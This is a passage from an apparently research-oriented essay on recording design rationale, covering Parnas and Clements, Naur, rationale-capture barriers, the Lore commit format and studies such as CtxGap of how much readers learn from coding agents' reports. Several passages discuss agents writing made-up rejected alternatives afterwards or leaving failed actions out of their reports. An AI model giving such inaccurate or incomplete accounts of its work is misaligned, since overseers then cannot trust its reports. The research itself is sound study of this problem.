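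### Parnas and Clements on tidying up the history

All these formats can make a decision look more orderly than it was. Parnas and Clements defend this in their 1986 paper *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It*.

Parnas and Clements say that no project has ever followed a perfectly rational process, in which designers would derive a program from its requirements much as mathematicians derive a theorem from axioms. Customers don't know exactly what they want, and designers learn many details only while building, which forces them to go back. Designers also make mistakes and sometimes choose an idea because they liked it on an earlier project. Parnas and Clements advise designers to follow the rational process as closely as they can and then to write the documents that it would have produced.

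Their main argument is that people who read software documentation want to understand the programs, "not to relive their discovery". Mathematicians likewise polish a proof before they publish it, and the published version may look nothing like the first, because readers care whether the theorem is true and not how its author discovered it.

They object in particular to "stream of consciousness" documents, which present information in the order the writer thought of it, because readers can't find what they are looking for or easily notice that something is missing. They recommend deciding which questions a document must answer before writing it, and putting each fact in only one place.

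A reasoning trace is a stream of consciousness in this sense, and an action log is also chronological. On Parnas and Clements's view, even a complete trace would make poor documentation. The agent might mention the single process early, return to it after reading a route file, and stop mentioning it while writing the test. A maintainer would have to find each passage and work out which one still applied. On this view, a written account is useful even when it contains nothing new, because it puts the information where a reader will look for it.

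They also describe "myopia", a fault in documents that people write near the end of a project. By then the writers take the major decisions for granted and record the small details they expect to forget. An agent that writes its report after the last test could do the same, listing the edits to the three route files and leaving out the choice of memory.

But Parnas and Clements depart from the ideal in one respect, by recording every alternative the designers considered and rejected, with the reasons for considering it and for rejecting it. These are statements about what happened, and an agent can make false ones, which goes beyond tidying up the account.

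Suppose the agent wrote the counter first and noticed only later that it depends on a single process. A document that states the dependence at the beginning changes the order of events, but a maintainer loses nothing. Suppose the document also says "we considered a shared store and rejected it", although the agent never thought of one. The maintainer may still find the comparison useful, but it would mislead a reviewer who wants to know how carefully the agent worked, and so how much else to check. Parnas and Clements were writing for maintainers, who need the justification for a design more than its history, whereas an agent's user often needs both.

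When a decision changes, decision records preserve more of the history than Parnas and Clements's approach does. Nygard says to keep the old record and mark it as superseded, while Parnas and Clements tell maintainers to rewrite every affected document so that the change looks like part of the original design. If the company later moved its counts to a shared store, a team that followed Nygard would still have ADR 7, with its reference to the unchecked number of processes. Under Parnas and Clements's approach, the team would have a description of the shared store that lists memory among the rejected alternatives.

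Parnas and Clements cite the requirements document their project produced for the A-7E aircraft's software as evidence that careful documents are worth the effort. Years after the software went into service, testers still used the document to choose their tests, and maintainers used it to describe what a change could and could not affect. This supports writing well-organised documents in general, but it is weaker support for recording rejected alternatives, because a requirements document describes what the software must do, not how its designers chose between ways of doing it.

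### Naur on what documents cannot hold

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, doubts that any document can do what Parnas and Clements expect. He argues that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He calls this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone with a theory of an activity can carry it out intelligently and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

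His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group had written a compiler that worked very well, and a second group wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group was highly motivated and had the full annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. Yet in several major cases it proposed patches that ignored facilities the compiler already had, though the documentation discussed them at length. The patches would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. The first group spotted the problems at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

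Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the original authors' help. After about ten years, one of those authors learned that the original structure was still visible but piecemeal additions had made it entirely ineffective.

Naur holds that a programmer's understanding goes beyond the documents in three areas. The programmer can explain how each part of the program relates to the part of the world it deals with, can justify the design of each part, and can respond well to a request for a change. Responding well depends on seeing which existing features of the program the new demand resembles. Naur thinks nobody can reduce this sense of similarity to rules, just as nobody can give criteria for what makes two faces or two tunes alike.

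For example, suppose the developer asks for an additional rate limit of 5,000 requests a day. With the existing limit, a restart does little harm because it wipes out less than a minute of counts. Reusing the code with the day in the key instead of the minute looks easy, but a restart late in the afternoon would then wipe out most of a day's counts. A programmer who understood the original choice would see that the daily limit is different. The decision record helps because it mentions restarts, but the reader still has to realise that losing the counts has become serious.

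Making a log longer does not bring it closer to a theory in Naur's sense, because a log is a sequence of actions and Naur holds that a theory has no inherent parts or order. A written account is one way a person who has the theory can present it in answer to a particular question. It can be accurate and useful, but it covers only the questions its author expected.

Naur calls a program dead once the team that holds its theory has dissolved, even if the program still runs, and says that reviving the theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". He still allows for attempts at revival in unusual circumstances, but otherwise advises against them because revival is at best costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original. He generally prefers that a new team solve the problem afresh.

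His evidence supports the softer version better. He took the compiler case and one other from his own experience or from people directly involved. The compiler case shows that one set of documents was not enough for one group, but not that no documents could have been enough. The original group also gave its corrections in words, so each thing the new group had missed could be put into words once someone asked, even if nobody could have written down every such answer beforehand.

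In practice, Parnas and Clements disagree with Naur about what new programmers need. Parnas and Clements say that good documents free them from depending completely on the old staff, while Naur says that they have to work closely with people who already have the theory. Applied to an agent, Naur's view would mean that the user should be able to question it as well as read its report. The harness can make this possible by loading a stored session into a new run, much as SWE-Clar copied an agent's context to ask it about the client's wishes. A company can't restore a dissolved team this way. But the new run may only be rereading the session and working out a new explanation, and Naur believed that a program's theory is bound to human beings.

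### Does a recorded rationale help?

Few controlled experiments have tested any of this. Falessi, Ali Babar and colleagues describe one in *Applying Empirical Software Engineering to Software Architecture* (2010). They say that, despite many arguments for documenting rationale, only one earlier study had measured people's performance in a controlled setting. They estimate that designing an experiment and preparing its materials can take up to 3,000 hours.

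The experiment tested a documentation method called Decision Goals and Alternatives (DGA). Fifty master's students in software engineering at the University of Rome "Tor Vergata" acted as designers, working with decisions from a real prototype in ambient intelligence, the field concerned with surroundings that respond to the people in them. They had to make decisions, both individually and in teams, as the requirements changed. The experiment compared how well they performed with DGA documents and without any documented rationale.

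The students made decisions more effectively when they had the documents, regardless of the kind of decision. The documents had no apparent effect on efficiency. The students also thought the method was useful.

The participants had to adapt a design after its requirements had changed, which is the task researchers originally wanted rationale to support. But Falessi and colleagues point out that architects usually have long experience, and that it is unclear how well students represent them. They also stress that the quality of an architectural decision is hard to measure, because it depends on how much the designers could know at the time, on other decisions outside their control, and on when the company wants a return on its investment.

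The study also compared DGA only with no rationale at all, so it can't show whether DGA's structure mattered or whether a few plain paragraphs would have done as well. It measured how well readers decided, not whether the documents described the original designers' real reasons. A plausible rationale written afterwards might have helped the students just as much, as Parnas and Clements would expect.

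If a later reconstruction can be useful, a language model could perhaps supply it on demand. *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five models on 100 software architecture decisions, 50 from posts on the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and 50 from issues and discussions on the code-hosting site GitHub. Human experts had provided a rationale for each decision, and Zhou and colleagues split each rationale into separate arguments. The models then had to produce their own arguments. All the material was newer than the models' training data, so they could not have memorised it.

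The researchers tried a simple prompt, a prompt that called for step-by-step reasoning, and a team of five cooperating agents. The results varied little:

| Measure | Range across the three approaches |
|---|---|
| Share of the experts' arguments that the models also gave (recall) | 62.7–71.5% |
| Share of the models' arguments that matched an expert's (precision) | 26.7–27.8% |

Most of the arguments that did not match were still sensible. Zhou and colleagues classed only 1.59 to 3.24 per cent as potentially misleading and another 4.12 to 4.87 per cent as of uncertain correctness. The models were old ones, such as GPT-3.5 and an early version of GPT-4, so current models may well do better.

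Roughly three in four of the models' arguments were not ones the experts had given. These extra arguments may help a maintainer by covering considerations the experts did not mention. But they are a problem for anyone who wants to know why a particular designer made a particular choice, because they are sensible and therefore harder to tell apart from the arguments the experts did give.

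## Why people rarely recorded their reasons, and whether agents change that

A later reader can tell a designer's actual reasons from other sensible ones only if the designer wrote them down, and few designers did. Researchers spent more than thirty years on tools for recording reasons, but few of the tools reached industry. The usual explanation is that people with a product to finish won't make the effort to record their reasons. A coding agent can write a page in seconds, so this explanation may no longer apply.

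### Four barriers between one designer and the next

In *Design Rationale: The Rationale and the Barriers*, Horner and Atwood (2006) asked why there were so many more papers about rationale systems than about their successes. They followed a reason from the designer who has it, into a record, and then to a later designer, and described four kinds of barrier along the way. The last column of this table is worded as if a human developer had written the rate limit.

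| Barrier | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Nobody can consider every alternative, so every record is incomplete | The developer never thinks about several processes |
| Capture | The designer considers something but doesn't record it | She rejects a shared store and writes nothing |
| Retrieval | A later reader can't find the reason, or the record answers a different question | Her explanation is in an old e-mail |
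| Usage | The reader finds the reason but can't tell whether it still applies | The e-mail describes a much smaller service |

Horner and Atwood write most about the difficulty of capturing reasons. Designers doing familiar work see nothing that needs explaining. When the work is unfamiliar or goes wrong, they have plenty to explain, but the problem takes all their attention. Some of their knowledge is tacit, meaning they can't put it into words. If they write the record afterwards, they may have forgotten what they considered.

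Designers also leave things out on purpose. They may be short of time, or fear that someone will hold a recorded reason against them. People who ignored an official procedure to get the work done are reluctant to document that they did.

Another obstacle is that the person who records a reason often isn't the one who benefits. Horner and Atwood take this point from Jonathan Grudin, who argued that groupware, or software for people who work together, runs into trouble when some people do the work and others get the benefit. The developer who explains her choice of memory spends ten minutes today to help whoever adds a second server two years later, and she will probably never learn whether the note was useful. Letting designers jot down loose text doesn't solve the problem, because it moves the work to the readers, who have to search the notes. If searching is too much trouble, nobody reads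 the notes, and designers then stop writing them.

Horner and Atwood add the organisation to these four barriers, because the people who build a rationale system have little control over what a company rewards.

### What recording reasons cost

Formal notations such as IBIS and QOC take more work than a quick note because the writer has to sort each thought into a category. D'Astous, Détienne and colleagues, in *Changing our view on design evaluation meetings methodology*, summarise a 1994 review by Simon Buckingham Shum and Nick Hammond. The review included some evidence that argument notations improved their users' reasoning and some that they hindered it. The evidence did not support the claim that such notations are easy to use. Buckingham Shum and Hammond accepted that recording useful reasons would always take some effort, and wanted researchers to reduce the part that produced nothing.

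Jeff Conklin and K. C. Burgess-Yakemovic, who published a field trial of the IBIS notation in 1991, were among the few to test a notation outside the laboratory. According to Horner and Atwood, even they held that designers should concentrate on solving problems rather than recording their decisions.

Kato and Hori (2004), in *A Comparative Study on Cost and Benefit of Capturing Design Rationale*, tried to reduce the work of recording reasons by reusing the e-mails in which engineers already discuss many decisions. Their method was to mark passages as issues or decisions and link them, without writing a separate analysis. They tested this annotation method with nine graduate students in aerospace engineering who had experience designing a satellite. Each student received three sets of real e-mails about a satellite's radio equipment, and used annotation on one set, IBIS on another and QOC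 on the third.

QOC took the least time, although Kato and Hori had expected it to be the slowest method and annotation the quickest. But the students also recorded the fewest issues with QOC, perhaps because they had to ignore whatever didn't fit its questions, options and criteria. Per issue recorded, QOC was the slowest method and annotation the fastest. All nine students used the three methods in the same order, with QOC last, so practice may have helped to speed it up. The experiment measured benefit only by the number of issues recorded and did not test whether anyone could use the records afterwards.

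Burge (2008), in *Design Rationale: Researching under Uncertainty*, surveyed evaluations of rationale systems and concluded that many projects, if not most, had received little or no empirical evaluation. Few studies had examined what practitioners needed. Branham, Harrison and McCrickard add in *Making Design Rationale Matter* that most tests took place in the laboratory and that field tests were often informal.

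With so little evidence, it isn't certain that effort stopped people from recording their reasons. They may also have had little use for the records, in which case making them easier to write would not help. But a finding that Horner and Atwood cite suggests that people did want reasons. Laurent Karsenty studied design evaluation meetings and found that people asked about rationale far more often than about anything else. The project's rationale documents answered only 41 per cent of those questions.

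### The case for agents, and a proposed format

Writing doesn't interrupt an agent as it does a person, because an agent works by producing text. If the agent in the rate-limit run compared memory with a shared store, the comparison may already be in its reasoning trace, and repeating it in the commit message takes almost no extra work. The harness can prompt for this every time, without relying on anyone's patience. Kato and Hori's idea of reusing existing text could then cover everything the agent put into words. The user often can't read the trace, so the commit message may be the only place where anyone else will see the comparison.

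Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, turns this argument into a format for commit messages. Stetsenko calls the reasoning that a commit leaves out its "Decision Shadow", and claims that agents already hold this reasoning when they commit a change and simply discard it. A Lore message opens with the purpose of the change, continues with a short explanation, and ends with labelled lines called trailers. Git, the program in which most software projects store their changes, already supports trailers, so the format itself needs no new software. If the invented agent had weighed all of the following, its message might look like this:

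```
Stop any one caller from overloading the public API

Each process counts requests by IP address and clock minute, and
refuses the 101st.

Constraint: Project does not use a shared store
Rejected: Counts in a shared store | needs another piece of software
Confidence: medium
Scope-risk: narrow
Reversibility: clean
Directive: Do not reuse for daily limits -- a restart clears the counts
Tested: 101st request to the search route is refused
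Not-tested: Several processes; several users behind one address
```

A constraint is a rule that shaped the decision and may still hold. A rejected option is followed by a vertical bar and the reason against it. The directive is an instruction to whoever changes the code next. `Scope-risk` is an estimate of how much of the system a mistake could affect, and another trailer, `Related`, points to other commits. Every trailer is optional.

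The format has a fixed place for rejected alternatives, which an architecture decision record lacks. Stetsenko intends it for smaller decisions, such as how one function handles errors, and still recommends separate decision records for choices that affect a whole project. Before changing a file, an agent would run a command that collects earlier decisions about that file, and the `Rejected` lines would keep the agent from retrying approaches that had already been ruled out.

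Lore has explicit fields for reasons, and the agent can list some assumptions under `Not-tested`. But none of its standard trailers is for work left undone, so the example doesn't mention the README or the export route. Lore allows new trailers, so a team could add one such as `Left-out`. An assumption can also be mislabeled. If the agent had written `Constraint: Service runs as a single process`, the next agent would probably treat an unchecked belief as an established fact.

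Stetsenko proposes a test of Lore but reports no results. Two teams would work on the same project for six months, one with Lore and one with ordinary commit messages. The measures would include how often agents complete their tasks and how often they propose an approach that the team has already rejected. With only one team on each side, any difference could be due to the teams rather than to Lore.

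### What remains when writing costs nothing

When records take less effort to write, they can take more effort to read. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared commit messages by agents and by people in the same software projects. Across 461 projects with enough commits by Claude Code, its typical message had 73 words, against 10 for a message by a person. This reverses Grudin's mismatch, because the work now falls on the reader instead of the writer.

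Review seems to take more effort when an agent wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code than for code written by people. The figure doesn't show how much of the increase, if any, came from reading long explanations.

A reviewer can leave the reading to another agent. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), agents were the only reviewers to comment on 57.63 per cent of the agents' pull requests that received a review. People were the only reviewers on 8.08 per cent, compared with 25.21 per cent for pull requests by people. Some maintainers will have read the changes without commenting. An agent can easily read a longer message, but if only an agent reads the reason for a choice, such as keeping counts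 in memory, the person responsible for the service still doesn't know it.

Some developers would skip the message and keep the whole session. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reviews 50 documents in which 31 organisations and individuals propose or adopt alternatives to pull requests. Several of the proposals would move the rationale into agents' conversations and session records, although only Zed, which makes a code editor, reported using a replacement. Keeping the session saves the small effort of writing a summary, but it leaves the reader with the sort of stream-of-consciousness document that Parnas and Clements advised against.

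Even short, well-labelled records are still hard to find. Suppose a developer later asks her agent to edit the server's configuration file so that the service starts four processes, which would break the rate limit. If the agent queries Lore for the file's history, it gets only the decisions about that file. The warning about running several processes is attached to a commit that changed `limit.py`. A search for "processes" would find it, but neither the developer nor the agent has any reason to think that the rate limit depends on this setting.

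Records also go out of date. The constraint "Project does not use a shared store" becomes false as soon as another team adds one, but the old Lore message will still contain it. Stetsenko says that a Lore message cannot drift out of step with the code, because Git stores it permanently with the change it describes, but this only ensures that the message stays with the right change. Lore includes a command for finding constraints that may be out of date. It can easily check how old a constraint is, but whether the constraint is still true may depend on facts stored outside the project, such as how many servers the company runs.

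The most serious difficulty is that an agent can only copy into its message what it has put into words. If it wrote `hits = {}` because small programs usually keep counts that way, its trace contains no comparison with a shared store. The agent is then much like a designer with tacit knowledge. It may also never have considered that the program could run in several processes, in which case Horner and Atwood's cognitive barrier applies to it as it does to people.

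As with DRL, an agent can fill in the fields with reasons it thought of afterwards. Stetsenko concedes that Lore doesn't solve the problem of trust, and that people may approve poor records without reading them properly. The proposed remedy is an automatic check, which could compare the `Tested` line with the action log, where line 10 shows that the test ran and passed. But the log contains nothing that would confirm or contradict the `Rejected` line.

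People's own reasons are missing too. The developer asked for 100 requests a minute without explaining what the limit was for, so the first line of the example message is the agent's guess. Reviewers often don't give reasons either. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) examines 654 rejected pull requests from five coding agents and a human baseline, and finds no explicit reviewer feedback in 67.9 per cent of them. If a reviewer rejects a shared store without saying why, no agent can record the reason.

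### What agents write by default

Few projects use a format like Lore, so it matters what agents write when nobody asks them for reasons. Two studies from January 2026 used AIDev, a public collection of GitHub pull requests, to compare how agents and people describe their changes.

Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared texts through their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two embeddings u and v, the standard measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

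```
similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)
```

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. To compare a commit message with its diff, Pham and Ghaleb had a model write a message from the diff alone, then measured how similar the real message was to it. They also compared each pull request description with the messages of the commits it covered, and had GPT-4o mark the commit messages. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared pull request descriptions directly with their diffs, using 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people.

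| Comparison | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Commit message with a message generated from the diff | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o's mark for the commit message, out of 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Pull request description with its commit messages | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Pull request description with the diff, by meaning | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Pull request description with the diff, by shared words | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The first three rows come from Pham and Ghaleb and the other two from Ogenrwot and Businge. Agents' texts matched the code slightly better than people's, but people were slightly better at summarising several commits in one description. The agents' pull requests in Pham and Ghaleb's study date from December 2024 to July 2025, so newer agents may write differently.

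These scores measure how closely a text follows the code, which is of little help to someone looking for reasons. Here are two possible descriptions of the rate limit:

- "Adds `limit()`, which counts requests by address and minute in `hits` and aborts with 429 after 100, and calls it from the search, orders and profile routes."
- "Keeps the counts in memory because a shared store would be another piece of software to run. We have not checked how many processes the service uses."

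The first description repeats the diff in words, so a reviewer who can read the code learns nothing from it. The second mentions a shared store and a number of processes, neither of which appears in the diff. A similarity measure would very probably score the first higher.

Pham and Ghaleb's comparison of commit messages shows this most clearly, because their standard was itself a message that a model had written from the diff. A commit message that matched it perfectly would contain only what anyone with the diff could have written. In the terms of information theory, if the message M is a function of the diff D, then

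```
H(M | D) = 0
```

where H(M | D) is the uncertainty about the message that remains for someone who already has the diff. Real messages score well below 1, so they may contain other information, but the score doesn't show whether that information is a reason. Ogenrwot and Businge likewise caution that their measures don't capture how well a reviewer understands the change. A description that follows the diff closely is still useful to a reader who wants a quick summary, and a very low score may be a sign that something in it is wrong.

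In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to check whether commit messages stated both what changed and why. They applied it to 2,823 messages from 675 pull requests in which agents had made security-related changes. The classifier found both in 70.4 per cent of the messages. The share ranged from 31.3 per cent for OpenAI Codex to 79.5 per cent for Devin, with Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor between 67 and 72 per cent. One person labelled 339 of the messages by hand, and the classifier agreed with 93.2 per cent of those labels.

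Rabbi and colleagues had no human messages for comparison, but they cite an earlier finding that about 44 per cent of commit messages omit either what changed or why, which would leave about 56 per cent with both. On those figures, agents give reasons more often than people do. But the two percentages come from different projects and periods, and one covers only security-related changes. Horikawa and colleagues compared agents with people in the same projects, but they measured message length, not whether the messages contained reasons.

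Reviewers did not seem to favour messages with reasons. They accepted the pull requests containing 45.6 per cent of the messages that gave both elements, compared with 58.0 per cent for the other messages. Much of that difference comes from which agent wrote the message, because Codex gave the fewest reasons and had the highest acceptance rates.

The classifier can also count a very general statement as a reason. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) examines 277 records of changes people made to skills, which are reusable sets of instructions for agents. In most cases, the commit message gave the goal of the change but not the more specific need behind it. In the rate-limit run, "to stop any one caller from overloading the API" would count as a reason, though it applies equally well to a limit that uses a shared store.

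## How much a reader can recover from commands, screen output and reports

A commit message can give a reason and still leave its reader unable to answer a simple question about the work. Xu and colleagues measured this problem in a study called CtxGap. OverclaimBench tested whether agents' reports were misleading about unread files, whereas CtxGap tests how much a reader can learn from a report. The researchers gave a reader one part of the record of an agent's run, asked questions about the run, and then repeated the questions with other parts of the record.

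### 4,799 questions about 37 tasks

The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported problems in Python projects, with hidden tests that show whether a fix works. In each run, the user told the agent to investigate without changing any code, then to implement a fix, then to run tests and report the result, and finally to assess the remaining risk. The researchers saved the record after each instruction, which gave them 148 checkpoints.

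They made and graded the questions in four steps:

1. A model read the record up to a checkpoint and extracted facts from it, each linked to its evidence. It sorted the facts into ten categories, such as failures, decisions and risks, and rated their importance from 1 to 3.
2. For a sample of the facts rated 2 or 3, a model wrote questions with reference answers.
3. A reader, also a model, answered each question three times from the material it had, without seeing the reference answer.
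4. A model acting as judge gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one, and 0 for a wrong answer or "unknown".

In the invented rate-limit run, a question might be "Which route file did the agent leave unchanged?", with `export.py` as the reference answer.

The researchers discarded 56 of the 4,855 questions because a reader could answer them fully from the task description or not at all from the full record. They weighted each remaining question by N/n, where N is the number of facts in its category at that checkpoint and n is the number of questions about those facts. This kept a category from losing influence just because the sample included few of its facts.

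| Who answered, and from what | Score |
|---|---|
| A reader with the agent's reports | 52.0% |
| A reader with the full terminal history | 73.6% |
| A reader with the full recorded context | 92.7% |
| The agent itself, when asked | 93.6% |

The terminal history is what a user sees when scrolling back through the session, where the harness may shorten long outputs. The full context contains every tool call and output, the model's narration (the remarks it writes between actions), and its reasoning trace.

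The researchers questioned the agent by copying its session at a checkpoint, including its reasoning, and putting the questions to the copy, which used no tools. The copy did barely better than a reader who was new to the session. Every reference answer came from the record, so knowing more would not have helped the agent. The test could therefore hardly have shown a larger gap, although a small one is also what one would expect if an agent mostly rereads the record to answer questions about its work.

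### What commands and outputs add

Xu and colleagues tried eleven combinations of material in all.

| Material | Average characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Latest report only | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| All reports and the last tool call | 6,849 | 52.5% |
| All reports and the last two tool calls | 7,179 | 52.5% |
| All reports and the narration | 7,533 | 54.5% |
| The same, with a header for each action | 13,065 | 63.9% |
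| The same, with the last 3 outputs | 14,554 | 65.7% |
| The same, with the last 10 outputs | 18,256 | 69.0% |
| Full terminal history | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| Full context without the reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
| Full context | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The study gives no score for commands and outputs alone. The closest combination is the full context without the reasoning, which still includes narration. Narration seems to add little, since it raised the score of a reader with the reports by only 2.5 points. The complete tool calls and outputs account for most of the further rise from 54.5 to 89.0 per cent. This is a rough estimate, because the larger views don't just add material to the smaller ones.

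Removing the reasoning trace lowered the overall score by only 3.7 points. Few of the questions were about the agent's reasons, so this result doesn't show that a reader can find those reasons without the trace. Of the 4,799 questions, 1,866 concerned general facts and 987 concerned progress. Only 298 were about decisions, 120 about rejected options and 102 about assumptions, together about 11 per cent. Even if removing the trace had made every question about rejected options unanswerable, that alone would have lowered the overall score by only about 2.5 points.

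The results by category compare the agent's own answers with those of a reader who had only the reports. They do not cover the reasoning-free view.

| Category | Questions | Agent's lead over the report reader, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 437 | 82.3 |
| Rejected options | 120 | 64.3 |
| Environment | 326 | 61.7 |
| Progress | 987 | 39.0 |
| Assumptions | 102 | 38.4 |
| Facts | 1,866 | 37.6 |
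| Decisions | 298 | 32.9 |
| Plans | 129 | 31.0 |
| Risks | 415 | 28.5 |
| Constraints | 119 | 26.1 |

Scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the reader with the reports scored at most 17.7 per cent on failures and 35.7 per cent on rejected options. The lead for decisions was about half as large as for rejected options. Agents' reports therefore resemble the design documents Morris and Paco complained about, which showed the chosen alternative more clearly than the rejected ones. The reader recovered risks comparatively well, perhaps because the user asked for them in the last instruction.

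A run on pytest, a testing tool, shows the kind of failure that reports omit. To test the original code for comparison, the agent backed up its changes and restored the original files. The command then stopped with an error before any test ran, leaving the project without the fix. The agent noticed, put its changes back and repeated the comparison successfully. Its reports described the eventual result but not the failed attempt. A maintainer doesn't need to know about that attempt, and Parnas and Clements would have left it out too, but a supervisor deciding whether to let the agent overwrite files unattended might want to know about it.

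The agents fixed the problem in 30 of the 37 tasks, but a successful repair did not mean that the reports were complete. At the final checkpoint of those 30 tasks, after the agent had assessed the remaining risk, the reader scored 57.1 per cent with the reports and 91.9 per cent with the full context.

### Mentioning something and giving enough detail

In a Django task, an agent wrote two scripts to test how the software starts a database program. One stood in for the database program and printed the settings it received. The other ran the connection code with and without a password. The agent's report mentioned testing with a fake database program, but it didn't identify the two scripts or explain what each did. Readers were asked to do both. The reader with the report failed in all three attempts, and the reader with the full context succeeded in all three.

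Two people examined 195 items that readers had failed to recover from reports. They judged separately whether the report mentioned the item and whether it gave enough detail to answer the question. Xu and colleagues then weighted these judgements to estimate how much of the whole shortfall each outcome accounted for.

| What the report contained | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
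| No mention | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| A mention without enough detail | 55.4% | 59.2% |
| Enough detail, but the reader still failed | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Unclear | 0% | 3.4% |

Both annotators found that mentions without enough detail were the largest group. They may not be a majority, because both 95 per cent confidence intervals start below 50 per cent (43.9 to 65.8 per cent and 49.3 to 69.1 per cent). An automatic classifier had labelled 71.1 per cent of the shortfall "not conveyed", but the annotators' work shows that this label can apply to things a report mentions. A study that only checks whether a report mentions something will therefore overestimate what readers learn from it.

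The researchers also added text to the reports for 99 of the items that were mentioned without enough detail. Adding another mention changed the average score of three reader models by −0.2 points (interval −2.7 to 2.5). Adding evidence from the tool calls and outputs raised the score by 18.9 points more than adding another mention did.

The first result is unsurprising, since the reports already mentioned all 99 items and the researchers did not design the new mentions to answer the questions. The second result is partly due to the study's design, because the researchers chose the evidence with the reference answers in view. In 11 cases, the evidence shared at least half of its wording with the reference answer, measured by matching eight-character sequences. Without those cases, the advantage of evidence over mentions falls to 13.8 points.

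Here are two sentences that the rate-limit agent could have put in its report:

- "The counter is in memory, which has limitations in larger deployments."
- "Each process keeps its own count, and I did not check how many the service runs. With four processes, one address could get 400 requests a minute through."

Both sentences mention the problem. An experienced web developer might work out the rest from the first, but anyone who reads the second knows what to check and what will happen if the assumption is false. How much detail is enough depends on the reader and their task. In CtxGap, enough detail means enough to give the reference answer, which can be more than a supervisor needs. For example, few supervisors would care about the names of the two Django test scripts.

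### Reports that tell the reader more

Longer reports are one remedy, but Xu and colleagues found that reports could also hold more information at the same length. When a model with the full context rewrote the reports at 129 checkpoints, keeping the total length roughly the same, the score rose from 67.2 to 75.5 per cent. Rewrites that focused on the kinds of information reports most often lacked scored 75.7 per cent, which is not a detectable improvement on the ordinary rewrites.

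In another experiment on 30 tasks, the researchers kept the reports and added a summary. The right-hand column below covers only information that a reader couldn't find in or infer from the original reports, so its first score is bound to be close to zero.

| Summary added to the reports | All questions | Information missing from the reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 1.7% |
| An ordinary summary of progress | 51.8% | 3.1% |
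| A structured summary with fixed headings | 59.7% | 28.1% |
| A targeted summary with the ordinary summary's length limit | 56.4% | 11.0% |
| A targeted summary without that limit | 68.6% | 60.2% |

The targeted summaries focused on failures, facts, progress and the environment, categories the researchers had chosen from other tasks. Much of the last version's advantage comes from being more than three and a half times as long as the ordinary summary.

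Asking for an ordinary progress summary barely reduced the agent's lead in the main set of tasks, from 64.3 to 64.0 points on rejected options and from 32.9 to 32.7 on decisions. A user who wants to know what the agent turned down, and why, probably has to ask for that specifically. None of these experiments tested such a request, because the targeted summaries didn't focus on decisions, rejected options or assumptions.

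### Enough to continue the work

Answering questions tests only indirectly whether a reader knows enough to act. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) tested this directly by interrupting a coding agent partway through a task and handing it to a second agent. The first agent ran on a Qwen model and started 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers interrupted it at up to three points in each task, such as after its first edit or its first test result, which gave 181 unfinished sessions. The second agent always received the original request and the files as they stood. In three of the four conditions, it also received either the raw trace or notes that the first agent had written from its event log.

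| What the second agent received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% solved, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 | 34.3%, 175 |
| Files and raw trace | 52.5%, 41 | 49.2%, 21 | 49.2%, 73 |
| Files and summary notes | 51.4%, 53 | 44.2%, 33 | 43.6%, 123 |
| Files and structured notes | 50.8%, 55 | 43.6%, 39 | 44.8%, 125 |

The table gives the median number of events, where an event is one action by the agent or one result from a tool. Agents with only the files needed about twice as many events as agents with the raw trace, or more, because they had to work out what the first agent had changed and tested. Notes saved fewer events than the raw trace, but with either kind of notes the second agent's first prompt had only about 10,000 characters, compared with 87,000 with the raw trace.

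The notes didn't reliably help agents solve more tasks. Their effect on the share solved was statistically significant only for Devstral. The files already contained a working fix at 61 of the 181 points, and an agent can also inspect the code and repeat the tests. When the goal is to finish a repair, the lack of an account therefore mostly means more work. But the experiment doesn't show that a second agent could recover the first one's reasons for rejecting a design, because it can pass the tests without learning them.

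### What the CtxGap scores can and cannot support

CtxGap used a single model, HY4-preview, to extract the facts, write the questions, answer them and do much of the grading, so its results might depend on that model. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the whole measurement on the same 37 runs with a DeepSeek model. The difference between reports and full context was 39.8 points, compared with 40.7 originally. Two people also graded answers to 360 of the original questions without knowing which material the reader had used. Their grades gave a difference of 40.5 points, compared with 41.0 from the model's grades.

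The questions may also favour exact detail. The annotators noticed that some reference answers required particular commands or line numbers, which there is often good reason to leave out of a report. Two models labelled a sample of questions by whether the answer needed this kind of detail. The difference between reports and full context was 47.9 points for the 85 questions that needed it and 36.9 points for the 74 that didn't. Both groups are small, but the difference among the 74 suggests that exact detail can't account for the whole result.

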